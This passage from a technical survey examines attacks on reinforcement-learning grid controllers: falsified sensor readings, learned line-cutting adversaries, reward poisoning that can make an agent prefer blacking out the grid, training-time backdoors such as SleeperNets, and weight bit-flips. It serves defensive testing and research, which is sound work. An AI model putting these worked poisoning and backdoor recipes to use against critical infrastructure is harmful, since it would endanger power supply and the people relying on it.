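where $J_\mu(o)$ is the matrix of slopes of the agent's output with respect to each part of its observation $o$. If those slopes are steep, a small error produces a large change in generation.

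Dini and colleagues added small random errors to the frequency and power-exchange readings of one area. This severely disturbed control in that area and also affected the other two areas. The errors stopped after 60 seconds, but the disturbance continued for several more seconds because the agent's observation includes a running total of past control error, which still contained the false values. Many conventional controllers also keep such a total, so this after-effect is probably not specific to learned controllers. A test should continue for some time after the last false reading to capture this effect.

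### Whether the false readings would pass a plausibility check

Grid operators check measurements before accepting them. State estimation finds the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, and bad-data detection raises an alarm if some readings fit it too poorly. For example, if two lines bring 60 and 40 megawatts into a substation that supplies a load of 100, the readings agree. If someone changes the 60 to 54, the measured incoming power is 6 megawatts less than the load.

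FGSM and PGD ignore these relationships. An attacker can change each pixel in an image independently, but voltages and flows in a grid depend on one another. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) makes this point about attacks on machine-learning programs that look for false data. An attack that treats measurements like pixels may produce readings that could not occur together in a real grid, and the ordinary check may then reject them. Experiments without such a check can therefore overstate the danger.

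Wan and colleagues made the false values more realistic by keeping them within physical limits on voltage and load. This rules out absurd individual readings, but readings that are all within range can still contradict one another. They left fuller physical constraints to future work. In *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023) then studied an agent for security-constrained optimal power flow, which means choosing low-cost generator outputs that keep the grid within its limits even after an outage. They found that false data can respect the nonlinear power-flow equations, pass bad-data detection and still mislead the agent. Bad-data detection therefore reduces the attacker's options, but an operator cannot assume that data that pass it are true.

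Another way to detect false readings is to check how much they change over time. In the battery study, an attack limited to small changes kept readings close to their true values, but the false readings varied more from one moment to the next than genuine ones did. Nearly 98% of those variations were still within the normal range, so a simple threshold would have caught few of them.

*DynaTrust-VVC* (Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava, 2026) uses the same 123-bus network as Chung and Zhang's experiment, but its controllers follow a fixed rule that adjusts reactive power in proportion to the voltage error. Each controller compares the voltage change a neighbour reports with the change it would expect from the power flowing in and out nearby. If the two changes differ, the controller immediately gives that neighbour's reports less weight, then restores the weight slowly.

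When the simulated attacker falsified the voltages at three neighbouring buses together, the system identified the attack within one minute in all 27 runs. A version that always trusted neighbouring readings never identified it, because the three false readings supported one another. But the system almost entirely missed a gradually growing error and a replay of old readings. Detection also did little to limit the damage. In the three-bus attack, control error was only about 3% lower than with no defence.

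Someone testing a learned agent should put the simulated false readings through the same checks that the operator will use, and publish the results with and without those checks. Bad-data detection in the control centre doesn't help an agent that takes raw readings straight from the sensors. When a check rejects a reading, the agent has to work with a gap or an estimate in its place. An attacker could cause that deliberately, so the tester should see what the agent does next before counting a rejected reading as harmless.

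### Cutting lines with a learned adversary

For forced outages, the attacker has to decide which line to cut and when. Pan and colleagues trained a second reinforcement-learning policy to make that decision. This adversary observes the grid and chooses a line from its permitted list. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, so with $\theta'$ for the adversary's own parameters, it solves

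$$\min_{\theta'} J(\theta, \theta') \quad \text{with } \theta \text{ fixed.}$$

The adversary may cut one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, from a list of roughly a sixth of the grid's lines. The researchers excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout, because cutting them would not test the agent.

They attacked the KAIST and PARL agents, which each won one of the 2020 L2RPN competitions. For comparison, they also ran an opponent that cut lines at random and one that favoured lines carrying more power. The larger grid has 36 substations and 59 lines, and an episode lasts at most 864 steps, or three days. The table gives the mean survival time in steps.

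| Attack | KAIST agent, 14-bus grid | KAIST agent, larger grid | PARL agent, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random outages | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random outages, weighted by flow | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned adversary | 160 | 35 | 7 |

On the larger grid, the KAIST agent normally lasted about two and a half days. It lasted less than five hours under random outages and about three hours under the learned adversary. Random outages alone caused 97% as much loss in survival time as the learned adversary did, so the attacker's strategy hardly mattered for this agent. In another evaluation of the same agent, the flow-weighted opponent did as much damage as the learned one. This suggests that the agent was generally unable to cope with losing a line, a weakness that a tester could have found quickly by disconnecting lines at random.

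Random outages also account for about 89% of the PARL agent's loss, but here the learned adversary made a bigger difference. The agent lasted almost nine hours under random outages and only about 35 minutes under the learned adversary. A tester who used only random outages would have found that the agent was fragile, but not how quickly a deliberate attack could make it fail. Random outages are a good first test because they are easy to run, but an agent that does well on them still needs testing against an adversary that has learned its weaknesses.

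Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, published a study of perturbed inputs a few months before Pan and colleagues, who believed they were the first to show that learned grid controllers were fragile. In the five years since these results, outages have become more demanding in some benchmarks. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, evaluated agents on a 118-bus Grid2Op grid with a built-in opponent that can force up to three lines out. Their agent predicts the overload risk of each possible action and considers only the safest ones. It survived up to 284% more steps than an agent trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, but without the risk predictions. This is evidence that better design helps on a difficult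 grid. However, unlike Pan and colleagues' adversary, the built-in opponent doesn't learn to exploit a particular agent, so an agent that does well against it could still do much worse against an adversary that has trained against that agent.

### Attacks developed against another agent

Pan and colleagues tested how well an attack developed on a substitute policy works against another policy, using three agents: the KAIST agent, the NANYANG agent (third in a 2020 competition), and D3QN, a basic example agent. Each figure is the number of steps the agent in that column survived. They used the worst of three evaluations, so some figures are lower than in the previous table.

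| Adversary trained against | KAIST agent | NANYANG agent | D3QN agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST agent | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG agent | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN agent | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The adversary trained against the KAIST agent did more damage to the NANYANG agent than the adversary trained against the NANYANG agent itself. The adversary trained against the weak D3QN agent was much less dangerous to the other two agents, probably because D3QN fails so easily that an adversary doesn't have to learn much to beat it. Anyone who trains an adversary against a substitute agent should therefore choose a strong one.

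The ranking of the agents also changes under attack. Without an adversary, the KAIST agent lasts much longer than the NANYANG agent, but under the adversary trained against KAIST, the KAIST agent lasts 18 steps and the NANYANG agent lasts 98. An operator who compared them only without an adversary would choose the agent that fails sooner under this attack.

False measurements designed for one agent can also harm others. Wan and colleagues calculated false measurements using one agent and fed them to two others trained with different algorithms. Both lost a large amount of reward, although the attacks were weaker than those made with the victim's own parameters.

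Pan and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's code is not a sufficient defence, and their table supports this. They also suggest that the adversary learns which lines are critical, rather than the peculiarities of one agent. If so, an attack that defeats several agents by cutting the same critical lines might also defeat a conventional controller, which would be a problem for the claim that reinforcement learning makes grid control fragile.

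### How much of the weakness comes from learning

Pan and colleagues didn't run a conventional controller under the same attack, so the fall from 738 steps to 35 doesn't show whether another controller would have kept the grid running. Part of the fall is due to the outages themselves. The experiment would need at least two more baselines, a controller that does nothing and a program that simulates the available actions and picks the best. The second can be hard to beat. On Dogoulis and Cordy's 14-substation grid, such a program survived 2,017 steps, compared with 1,679 for a plain PPO agent.

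For false measurements, two groups did make the comparison, and they got opposite results.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2023) simulated a four-generator microgrid cut off from the main grid. They compared learned voltage controllers with model predictive control (MPC), a conventional method that chooses actions using a model of the system. They also tested a version of MPC that discards neighbours' readings if they look too high or too low. The attacker was a learned policy that could change each voltage reading by up to 10% and each frequency reading by up to 1%.

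Chen and colleagues compared MPC with learned controllers on a 6-bus example and the 39-bus grid, where the controllers set generators, inverters and storage. Their attacker tried to distort the controller's actions as much as possible within a budget of 5%. In both studies, the learned controllers used PPO or A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm.

| Experiment | MPC | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
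| Chen and colleagues, 6-bus: mean reward before → under attack | −0.67 → −0.73 | −0.13 → −5.91 | −0.31 → −3.06 |
| Chen and colleagues, 39-bus: mean reward before → under attack | −1.41 → −2.44 | −2.91 → −15.44 | −1.42 → −8.21 |
| Shereen and colleagues: largest voltage deviation under the strongest attack tried | 0.169 (0.133 with discarding) | 0.066 | 0.089 |

The learned controllers lost far more reward in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In Shereen and colleagues' experiment, the learned controllers let the voltage deviate at most about half as far as MPC did.

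The usual way of presenting these results makes the learned controllers look slightly more robust than they are. An attacker trained against the PPO controller caused a deviation of only 0.048, just inside the normal limit of 0.05. But an attacker trained against MPC pushed the same PPO controller to 0.066, so training against PPO had evidently not found the best attack on it. Shereen and colleagues think the learned controllers are harder to train against because they act more randomly. This randomness offers little protection if an attacker can train against a smoother controller and then use the attack on the learned one.

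Still, the learned controllers' advantage is probably real in this microgrid. Random errors did more damage to the standard MPC controller than the optimised attacks did to the learned ones, and a badly trained attacker can't explain that. Part of the reason may be that the standard MPC controller reads its neighbours' measurements as well as its own, so false values reach it by more routes, while each learned controller uses only local readings. However, the version of MPC that discards suspicious readings also ended up relying on local measurements, and it still did worse than the learned controllers.

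The two comparisons differ in almost everything else. One lasts about a second on an isolated microgrid, and the other concerns generators and storage on a larger network. The controllers called MPC also differ. The microgrid controller adjusts voltage in proportion to its own error and its differences from its neighbours, while Chen and colleagues' controller uses a simplified power-flow model of the whole grid. Chen and colleagues' figures are also noisy. The PPO agent's reward under attack on the 39-bus grid has a standard deviation of 12.5, and the same agent scored better with random errors than with none.

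The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that learned controllers are more or less robust than conventional ones. Chen and colleagues also attacked a topology agent, and its survival fell from about 18 steps (an hour and a half) to 5. This result adds little, because the agent was unfit to run a grid even without an attack.

A more recent result also makes it risky to rely on the favourable microgrid comparison. In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) simulated cooperating learned controllers for six inverters on an isolated 14-bus network. The controllers worked well under normal conditions but became unstable when the attacker falsified measurements or altered the voltage targets sent to the inverters. Sharing measurements to cooperate may have removed the advantage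 that the learned controllers in the earlier study gained from using only local readings. An operator choosing between a learned and a conventional controller should test both on its own network, with the same false readings and outages, and test each against attacks developed for the other.

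## Attacks on the training reward

In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the rewards that an agent receives during training. The agent learns a different policy from them, and the damage stays in the model parameters after the attack ends. False measurements and forced outages, by contrast, affect a trained agent without changing its policy. Most of the evidence on reward poisoning comes from video games, simulated robots and very small teaching examples. Energy researchers have published only a few experiments, and none appears to involve an agent that controls a transmission grid.

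### From a false reward to a bad policy

An agent that considered only the next reward would make poor decisions. Reinforcement learning therefore estimates the value of each action, meaning the reward expected now plus the reward expected later. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After every step, it moves one estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just experienced. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, write this update under attack as

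$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward, $\delta_t$ is what the attacker adds, $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a false reward that continues for long enough can change its choice. Each update also uses the estimates for the next state, so an agent that overrates one state will also overrate the actions that lead to it. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO make an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected, so false rewards distort their choice of actions too.

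Suppose an agent has two actions that both return it to the same state. Action A earns 1.0 and action B earns 0.8, and the later rewards are equal, so the two values differ by 0.2. An attacker subtracts 0.11 from A's reward and adds 0.11 to B's. The agent now receives 0.89 for A and 0.91 for B, and after enough steps it prefers B. A fixed change of 0.1 to each reward would produce a tie, and anything smaller would leave A ahead. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, but the agent now earns 0.2 less true reward at every step than it would by choosing A.

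The attacker could also leave B's reward unchanged and subtract 0.21 from A's. Each change is larger, but the attacker soon needs to make very few, because once the agent prefers B, it takes A only when it explores.

### Subtracting the same amount from every reward

Taking a constant off every reward looks harmless, because it doesn't favour any action. In a task that never ends, it really is harmless. If the attacker subtracts $\Delta$ at every step, the value of every action falls by

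$$\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 60$, every value falls by 6,000 and the ranking of the actions stays the same.

A power-grid episode can end early, so the policy affects how many steps an attacker's penalty applies to. Suppose each normal step earns 50 and an episode lasts at most 864 steps. Surviving to the end earns 43,200. If the attacker subtracts 60 from every normal step, each step earns −10 and surviving to the end earns −8,640. An immediate blackout earns 0 under the reward formula that Pan and colleagues use, so the best policy is to black out the grid at once. Grid2Op's example reward of −10 for a blackout wouldn't prevent this, because the blackout penalty would have to be more than 8,640.

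A smaller shift can do damage that is harder to notice. The table also includes a policy that runs the grid more cheaply, earning 58 per step, but fails after 700 steps.

| Subtracted from each normal step | Survive 864 steps at 50 | Fail after 700 steps at 58 | Immediate blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43,200 | 40,600 | 0 |
| 20 | 25,920 | 26,600 | 0 |
| 60 | −8,640 | −1,400 | 0 |

With a shift of 20, every normal step still earns a positive reward, but the agent learns to save money and fail after nearly two and a half days, which makes it look mediocre rather than sabotaged.

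Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the general case. If the attacker subtracts $\Delta$ from a randomly chosen fraction $\kappa$ of the steps, the agent ends up maximising

$$V^\pi - \kappa\,\Delta\,L^\pi$$

where $V^\pi$ is the true expected reward of policy $\pi$ and $L^\pi$ is the expected length of an episode. The attack achieves nothing if $L^\pi$ is the same for every policy. To make an immediate blackout the best choice in the example, $\kappa\Delta$ has to exceed 50, so an attacker who can subtract at most 60 must alter more than 83% of the steps. Attackers who choose which actions to penalise need far fewer changes.

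### Poisoning and honest mistakes

Developers often shift or rescale rewards to make training more stable, so they could cause the same failure by accident. A badly designed reward can do as much harm as an attack. Zetto and colleagues greatly shortened an agent's survival just by changing its reward. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish more generally between unwanted behaviour that comes from poor data or training practices and unwanted behaviour that an attacker put into a trained model.

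In reward poisoning, the agent receives different rewards from the ones its developers intended. A tester can look for this by recording the states, actions and rewards during training, then comparing each recorded reward with one recalculated using a trusted copy of the code. A mismatch means tampering or a bug. If the rewards match and the agent still behaves badly, the reward formula may be at fault. The comparison will not detect a harmful formula that an insider wrote and got approved, because the trusted copy would contain it too.

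Correcting the reward formula and retraining the controller will fix a design mistake, but after poisoning the developers must also remove the source of the tampering.

### How large the changes have to be

An attacker may want the agent to learn any policy that performs badly (an untargeted attack) or a specific policy $\pi^\dagger$, which may differ from normal behaviour in only a few states (a targeted attack). Zhang and colleagues worked out how much an attacker must be able to change each reward for a targeted attack on Q-learning to succeed. Their attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, watches the agent's estimates as it learns, and can change each reward by at most $\Delta$.

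Let $G(s)$ be the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions in state $s$. An attacker who always uses the full budget can move any value by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. By raising one action and lowering another, they can therefore close a gap of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. If the budget is below

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s G(s)$$

no attack can change the agent's preferred action permanently in any state, and it eventually learns the correct policy. A second threshold, $\Delta_2$, uses the largest gap between the correct action and the target action instead of the smallest $G(s)$. Below it, the attacker cannot impose the whole target policy, although the agent may not settle on the correct policy either.

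For the threshold above which an attack is always feasible, Zhang and colleagues construct the attack. They raise the values of the target actions by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, lower those of the other actions by the same amount, and work backwards to the rewards that would produce these values. This succeeds if the budget exceeds

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_{s \in S^\dagger} G^\dagger(s)$$

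where $S^\dagger$ is the set of states the attacker cares about and $G^\dagger(s)$ is how much better the best other action is than the best target action.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the thresholds for a toy task in which an agent moves left or right along five positions. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, and reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants an agent at the left-hand end to keep moving left into the wall. The table compares this task with the two-action example above. Both use $\gamma = 0.9$.

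| | Two-action example | Five-position task |
|---|---|---|
| Attack impossible below | 0.01 | 0.0069 |
| Attack always feasible above | 0.19 | 0.132 |

In the two-action example, a fixed change succeeds once it exceeds 0.1, which is between the two thresholds. The lower threshold is conservative because it covers every possible sequence of false rewards, including changes that the attacker times to exploit what the agent has learned so far. The upper threshold isn't tight either, since attacks in the five-position task succeeded with a budget of 0.1.

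The provably safe range would be very small for most grid-control agents, because they have to plan over hundreds of steps and their $\gamma$ is therefore close to 1. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 in the two-action example reduces the lower threshold from 0.01 to 0.001. The smallest gap may also be close to zero in topology control, because several switching actions can relieve the same overload. An attacker could then reverse some of the agent's preferences with tiny changes, but choosing the worse of two nearly equal actions does little harm. The attacker needs a larger change in the dangerous states, where the wrong action is much worse than the right one.

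### Attackers who respond to the agent's progress

A non-adaptive attacker follows a fixed rule that gives the same false reward whenever the agent takes a given action in a given state. An adaptive attacker also takes into account what the agent has learned so far. It can therefore steer the agent to the states that matter for the attack by temporarily rewarding the moves that lead to them, whereas a non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the agent to reach those states on its own.

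This can make the adaptive attack much faster. In the five-position task, a non-adaptive attack with a budget of 0.2 took about 9,400 steps to impose the target policy. An adaptive attack with a budget of 1 took about 30, and an improved version took 13. The larger budget explains part of this difference, and with a budget of 0.1 the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones. But when both had a budget of 2, the non-adaptive attack's time grew exponentially with the number of positions, while the adaptive attack's time grew linearly.

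Exponential growth would make a non-adaptive attack impractical on a real grid because the grid has so many states. However, this result depends on the agent storing a separate estimate for every state and action. A neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so an attacker probably doesn't have to wait for the agent to visit them all.

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) studies an adaptive attack outside toy tasks, on a learned controller for wireless networks. The attacker leaves the rewards alone while the agent does badly, then reverses their sign or shrinks them once it does well. Shrinking every reward by the same factor would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but shrinking only the rewards for good performance makes that performance look mediocre.

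If an agent learns from stored records instead of a live simulator, the attacker can see all the data before changing any of it. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021), a survey, describes an attack by Ma and colleagues that looks for the smallest total change to the stored rewards that makes the agent learn the policy the attacker wants. In one example, slight changes to the reward at each time step were enough to steer a simulated vehicle to a destination the attacker chose. The attack is relevant to operators who want to train an agent on records of past grid operation.

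### Attackers who know little about the training

Few outsiders would have the knowledge that Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker has. Xu and colleagues studied a black-box attacker who doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment works, and sees only the current state, action and reward. This attacker also has too little memory or computing power to learn from past steps. The attack is untargeted and aims to make the agent's best policy as bad as possible.

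Two proposed attacks alter the training reward to penalise certain actions. In "action evasion", the attacker picks an arbitrary action in each state and penalises the agent for taking it. In some important state, the penalised action will probably be the one the agent needs. In "action inducing", the attacker picks an arbitrary action in each state and penalises all the others, so the agent learns effectively random behaviour. Both attacks require few changes to the reward because the agent soon learns to avoid the penalised actions.

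Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making simple robots run. They used six learning algorithms across these tasks and let the attacker alter between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. Both attacks usually made the agent much worse, while random changes of the same size usually had little effect. There were exceptions, such as one algorithm learning to land the spacecraft, which the attacks barely affected. They judged each attack by the best policy the agent had at any point in training, so when an attack worked, even a developer who kept the best version from the whole run would have had a bad policy.

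They also required the attacker's total change to the rewards in one episode to be less than the difference between the best and worst possible episode rewards. In the grid example, this limit would be 43,200 if a blackout were the worst outcome. Subtracting 60 from the reward at each of the 864 steps changes the total by 51,840, so the limit would rule out this constant shift. This suggests that someone watching the total reward per episode could easily notice the shift.

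Action evasion may be weak against topology agents. Xu and colleagues compare a maze with one route to an open space with many, and expect the attack to have little effect in the open space because the agent can take another route. A grid probably has both kinds of situation, since many actions are adequate on a quiet day but only a few may prevent a cascading failure after an outage.

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to targeted attacks. Their attacker replaces the true reward $r(s,a)$ with

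$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \Delta \cdot d\big(a,\, \pi^\dagger(s)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the agent's action and the target action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker only subtracts a penalty and never needs to know how the true reward works. Xu and Singh call this an "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because the penalty depends only on the state and the action. With small budgets, it led agents to take actions close to the target ones in standard tasks such as driving an underpowered car up a hill.

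Both papers assume that the agent learns efficiently, meaning it finds a nearly optimal policy for whatever rewards it receives. A better learning algorithm therefore does not by itself protect against the attack, and it could make the attack more reliable.

### Planting a backdoor during training

A backdoored agent behaves normally until a trigger appears in its observation. To plant a backdoor during training, the attacker inserts the trigger into a few observations and raises the reward when the agent responds with the target action, so the agent learns to associate the trigger with that action. According to *Angel or Demon* (2026), altering less than 1% of the recorded training steps is enough for this attack to work.

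In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues describe what they believe were the first such attacks on deep reinforcement learning. They used six Atari games, and the trigger was a small patch in the corner of the screen. When the patch was present, the agent received a reward of +1 for taking the target action and −1 for any other action. The attack worked with 20,000 of 80 million training states poisoned, or 0.025%.

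One study considered a dishonest training company that can alter everything, including the agent's actions, and a weaker attacker who supplies only the training environment and can alter only states and rewards. In the game Breakout, the weaker attacker's backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 26 steps when shown the patch that triggers the backdoor, compared with 723 for a normal agent shown the same patch. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 621 steps and the normal agent 613.

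Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove in *SleeperNets* that fixed rewards of this kind can fail in two ways. The reward for the target action may be too small to make up for what the agent loses later, so the agent ignores the trigger. Or it may be so large that the agent changes its normal behaviour to collect it more often, which reveals the attack.

The first problem is severe in a power grid. If the target action opens a line whose loss soon causes a blackout, a bonus of 60 cannot make up for losing most of the 43,200 in reward that the agent would earn by avoiding the blackout.

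SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting the false rewards to the situation. It cancels the later rewards that the agent would otherwise expect after the trigger, so the agent's total reward from that point depends only on whether it chooses the target action. It also corrects the reward just before the trigger, so that the values of ordinary states don't change. In theory, the best policy in the poisoned training is then also the best policy for the normal task, except that it takes the target action when the trigger appears.

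The table compares SleeperNets with a version of TrojDRL that cannot alter the agent's actions. "Success" is how often the poisoned agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. "Reward kept" is the poisoned agent's reward during training as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's, capped at 100%.

| Task | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: reward kept | TrojDRL: success | TrojDRL: reward kept |
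|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on a motorway | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Steering a robot car safely | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Trading bitcoin | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Car racing | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |

Attacks with fixed rewards did almost as well as SleeperNets on the two Atari games but much worse on most of the other tasks. Atari results alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how hard it is to plant a backdoor in other tasks. The figures are averages of only three training runs per task, and the attacker needed access to the training machine.

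The false rewards in SleeperNets can become very large, as Rathbun, Amato and Oprea acknowledge, and a developer who looks for outliers might notice them. A grid-control agent that earns 50 per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, expects up to about 5,000 in later rewards. To cancel them, the attack would have to record a reward of nearly −5,000 for a step that normally earns 50. But the attack also reached almost 100% success in the motorway task without this cancellation, so an attacker might be able to avoid such outliers. Only an experiment on a simulated grid could show whether the attack still works without cancellation when a blackout loses the agent hundreds of steps of reward.

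Newer attacks try to keep the false rewards within the normal range. The attack in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits how far the total reward can depart from normal, and it still succeeded nearly 100% of the time across 12 Atari games. *CS-GBA* (2026) targets agents that learn from stored data. It alters 5% of the records and can set their rewards to the 75th percentile of the dataset, which is high but not unusual, so a search for extreme values would miss them.

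In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor without changing or seeing the rewards, although Ashcraft and colleagues had written in 2025 that altering the reward seemed to be mandatory. The attacker supplies the simulator used for training. When the trigger appears and the agent doesn't take the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's choices with random actions for several steps. Random actions reduce the agent's reward in almost any task, so it learns to take the target action when the trigger appears. The backdoor also worked on a real wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision at a crossing.

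Recalculating the rewards wouldn't reveal this attack, because they are correct for what happened in the simulator. The tester would also have to check that the simulator carried out the actions the agent chose. Grid2Op calculates the reward itself, so a tampered copy could falsify either the rewards or the actions.

The trigger also has to reach the agent once it is in use. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), another study with a real robot, points out that attackers may control only some of an agent's inputs. On a grid, an attacker might be able to falsify the readings from only one substation.

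An attacker can avoid this difficulty by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally. Ashcraft and colleagues found that such triggers can take more effort to plant and are harder for agents to learn, but still work in small simulated tasks. The dishonest employee in the earlier threat model chose a trigger of this type, high demand, and needs no access after training. But ordinary tests may include evenings with high demand and set off the backdoor. A rarer combination of conditions would be safer for the attacker, but would also occur less often on the real grid.

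An attacker can also add a backdoor after training by changing the model parameters directly, or plant one through poisoned updates in shared training.

### Experiments on energy systems

*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on machine learning in power systems. It finds far less research on poisoned training than on false inputs to trained models, and attributes this to the common assumption that training is secure. Most of the poisoning studies it describes concern demand forecasts or programs that detect theft and false data. The only reinforcement-learning example is an agent that sets energy prices.

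*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that sets prices for microgrids and learns from the data their controllers send back. The attacker has compromised a small fraction of these controllers and alters their trajectories, the recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, so that the learning step computed from them points in the opposite direction.

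Simple arithmetic shows what this can do. Suppose every honest controller suggests the same step $g$, and a fraction $f$ of the controllers report $-kg$ instead. The average step is then

$$(1-f)\,g - f k\, g$$

If 5% of the controllers are compromised and $k = 1$, the agent still learns in the right direction, but at 90% of its normal speed. At $k = 19$ it stops learning, and at higher values of $k$ it learns to do the opposite of what it should.

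Gunn and colleagues likewise found that small changes slowed the agent's learning considerably and larger ones made it operate at a loss. Customers who produce and consume electricity paid more, used their batteries less and had higher peak demand. The researchers proposed a defence that removes the most influential trajectories from the training data.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that poisoned training can harm a learned controller in an energy system. The attack came through equipment in the field rather than the computer that ran the training, so securing that computer wouldn't have stopped it. But the agent set prices and didn't operate the network. The attacker also altered whole trajectories, so the experiment doesn't show what false rewards alone would do.

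*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control*, presented in November 2025, tests an agent that keeps voltage and frequency stable in an isolated microgrid. The study comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. The agent uses a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning. The simulated attacks include false measurements, backdoors, reward poisoning and combinations of these. The paper reports that even subtle manipulation of the reward can seriously degrade control without alerting conventional monitoring, while large sensor errors do more damage but are easier to detect.

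It isn't clear whether the reward attack in this study poisoned the agent's training. The study's summary describes the attacks as targeting the "observation and actuation channels of the trained DQN", which suggests they took place after training. A trained policy normally doesn't use the reward to choose its actions, so changing the reward then can affect the grid only if the agent is still learning or receives the reward as an input. The study measures damage partly by the fall in reward, which a falsified reward could cause even if the microgrid ran normally. The result is therefore weak evidence about training attacks unless the agent kept learning during the test.

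Taher and Sarwat also name reward feedback as a weakness of their cooperating microgrid controllers, but they didn't attack it.

There appears to be no published study of reward poisoning or backdoors planted during training in agents that control the topology of transmission grids. Researchers could start by training the same agent on the 14-substation grid in Grid2Op, several times with correct rewards and several times with altered ones. They would then have to compare survival times rather than the rewards recorded in training.

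The results from games may overstate the danger for complete grid-control agents, because false rewards cannot change the fixed rules and simulation checks that usually surround the policy. If a backdoor caused the policy to propose opening a line, and this would immediately overload a neighbouring line, the simulation would probably show the overload and the agent could reject the action. But if opening the line only left the grid unable to survive the next outage, a check of present flows would miss the problem.

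## Attacks on the model parameters

A parameter attack changes the numbers that determine how the controller acts. Reward poisoning works only if the controller learns from the false rewards, whereas altered parameters take effect as soon as the controller uses them. The controller can then choose the wrong action even if its measurements are accurate and its original training was sound. Most of the experiments on these attacks involve image classifiers, video games and small robots.

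### What one altered weight can do

Suppose a policy watches the loadings of two lines, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and scores its two possible actions:

$$\text{reconfigure} = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad \text{do nothing} = 1.0$$

The agent takes the action with the higher score. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.4, "reconfigure" scores 1.4 and the agent chooses it. If an attacker reduces the weight from 2 to 1, "reconfigure" scores 0.5 and the agent does nothing.

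The change affects every later decision too. If the second loading stays at 0.4, the original policy reconfigures once the first loading passes 0.7. The altered policy waits until the first loading passes 1.4, when the line is 40% over its limit. A check for false measurements won't detect the change, because the measurements are true.

Hardware faults can also change a weight, because computers store each one as a row of bits. Some systems save memory by storing weights as eight-bit whole numbers and multiplying them by a fixed step $\Delta$. In the usual format, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1:

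$$w = \Delta\left(-128\,b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i\, b_i\right)$$

The number 64 is 01000000. Flipping the top bit gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64. If the step is 1/32, the weight in the example changes from 2 to −2, and "reconfigure" scores −2.2. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change the weight to about 2.03 and the score to 1.43, and the agent would still act.

Most training software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which some bits set the scale. Flipping one of these bits can turn 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. The format also includes infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity. No number is larger or smaller than NaN, so a program that selects the action with the highest score may pick an arbitrary action if one of the scores is NaN.

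### A replaced parameter file

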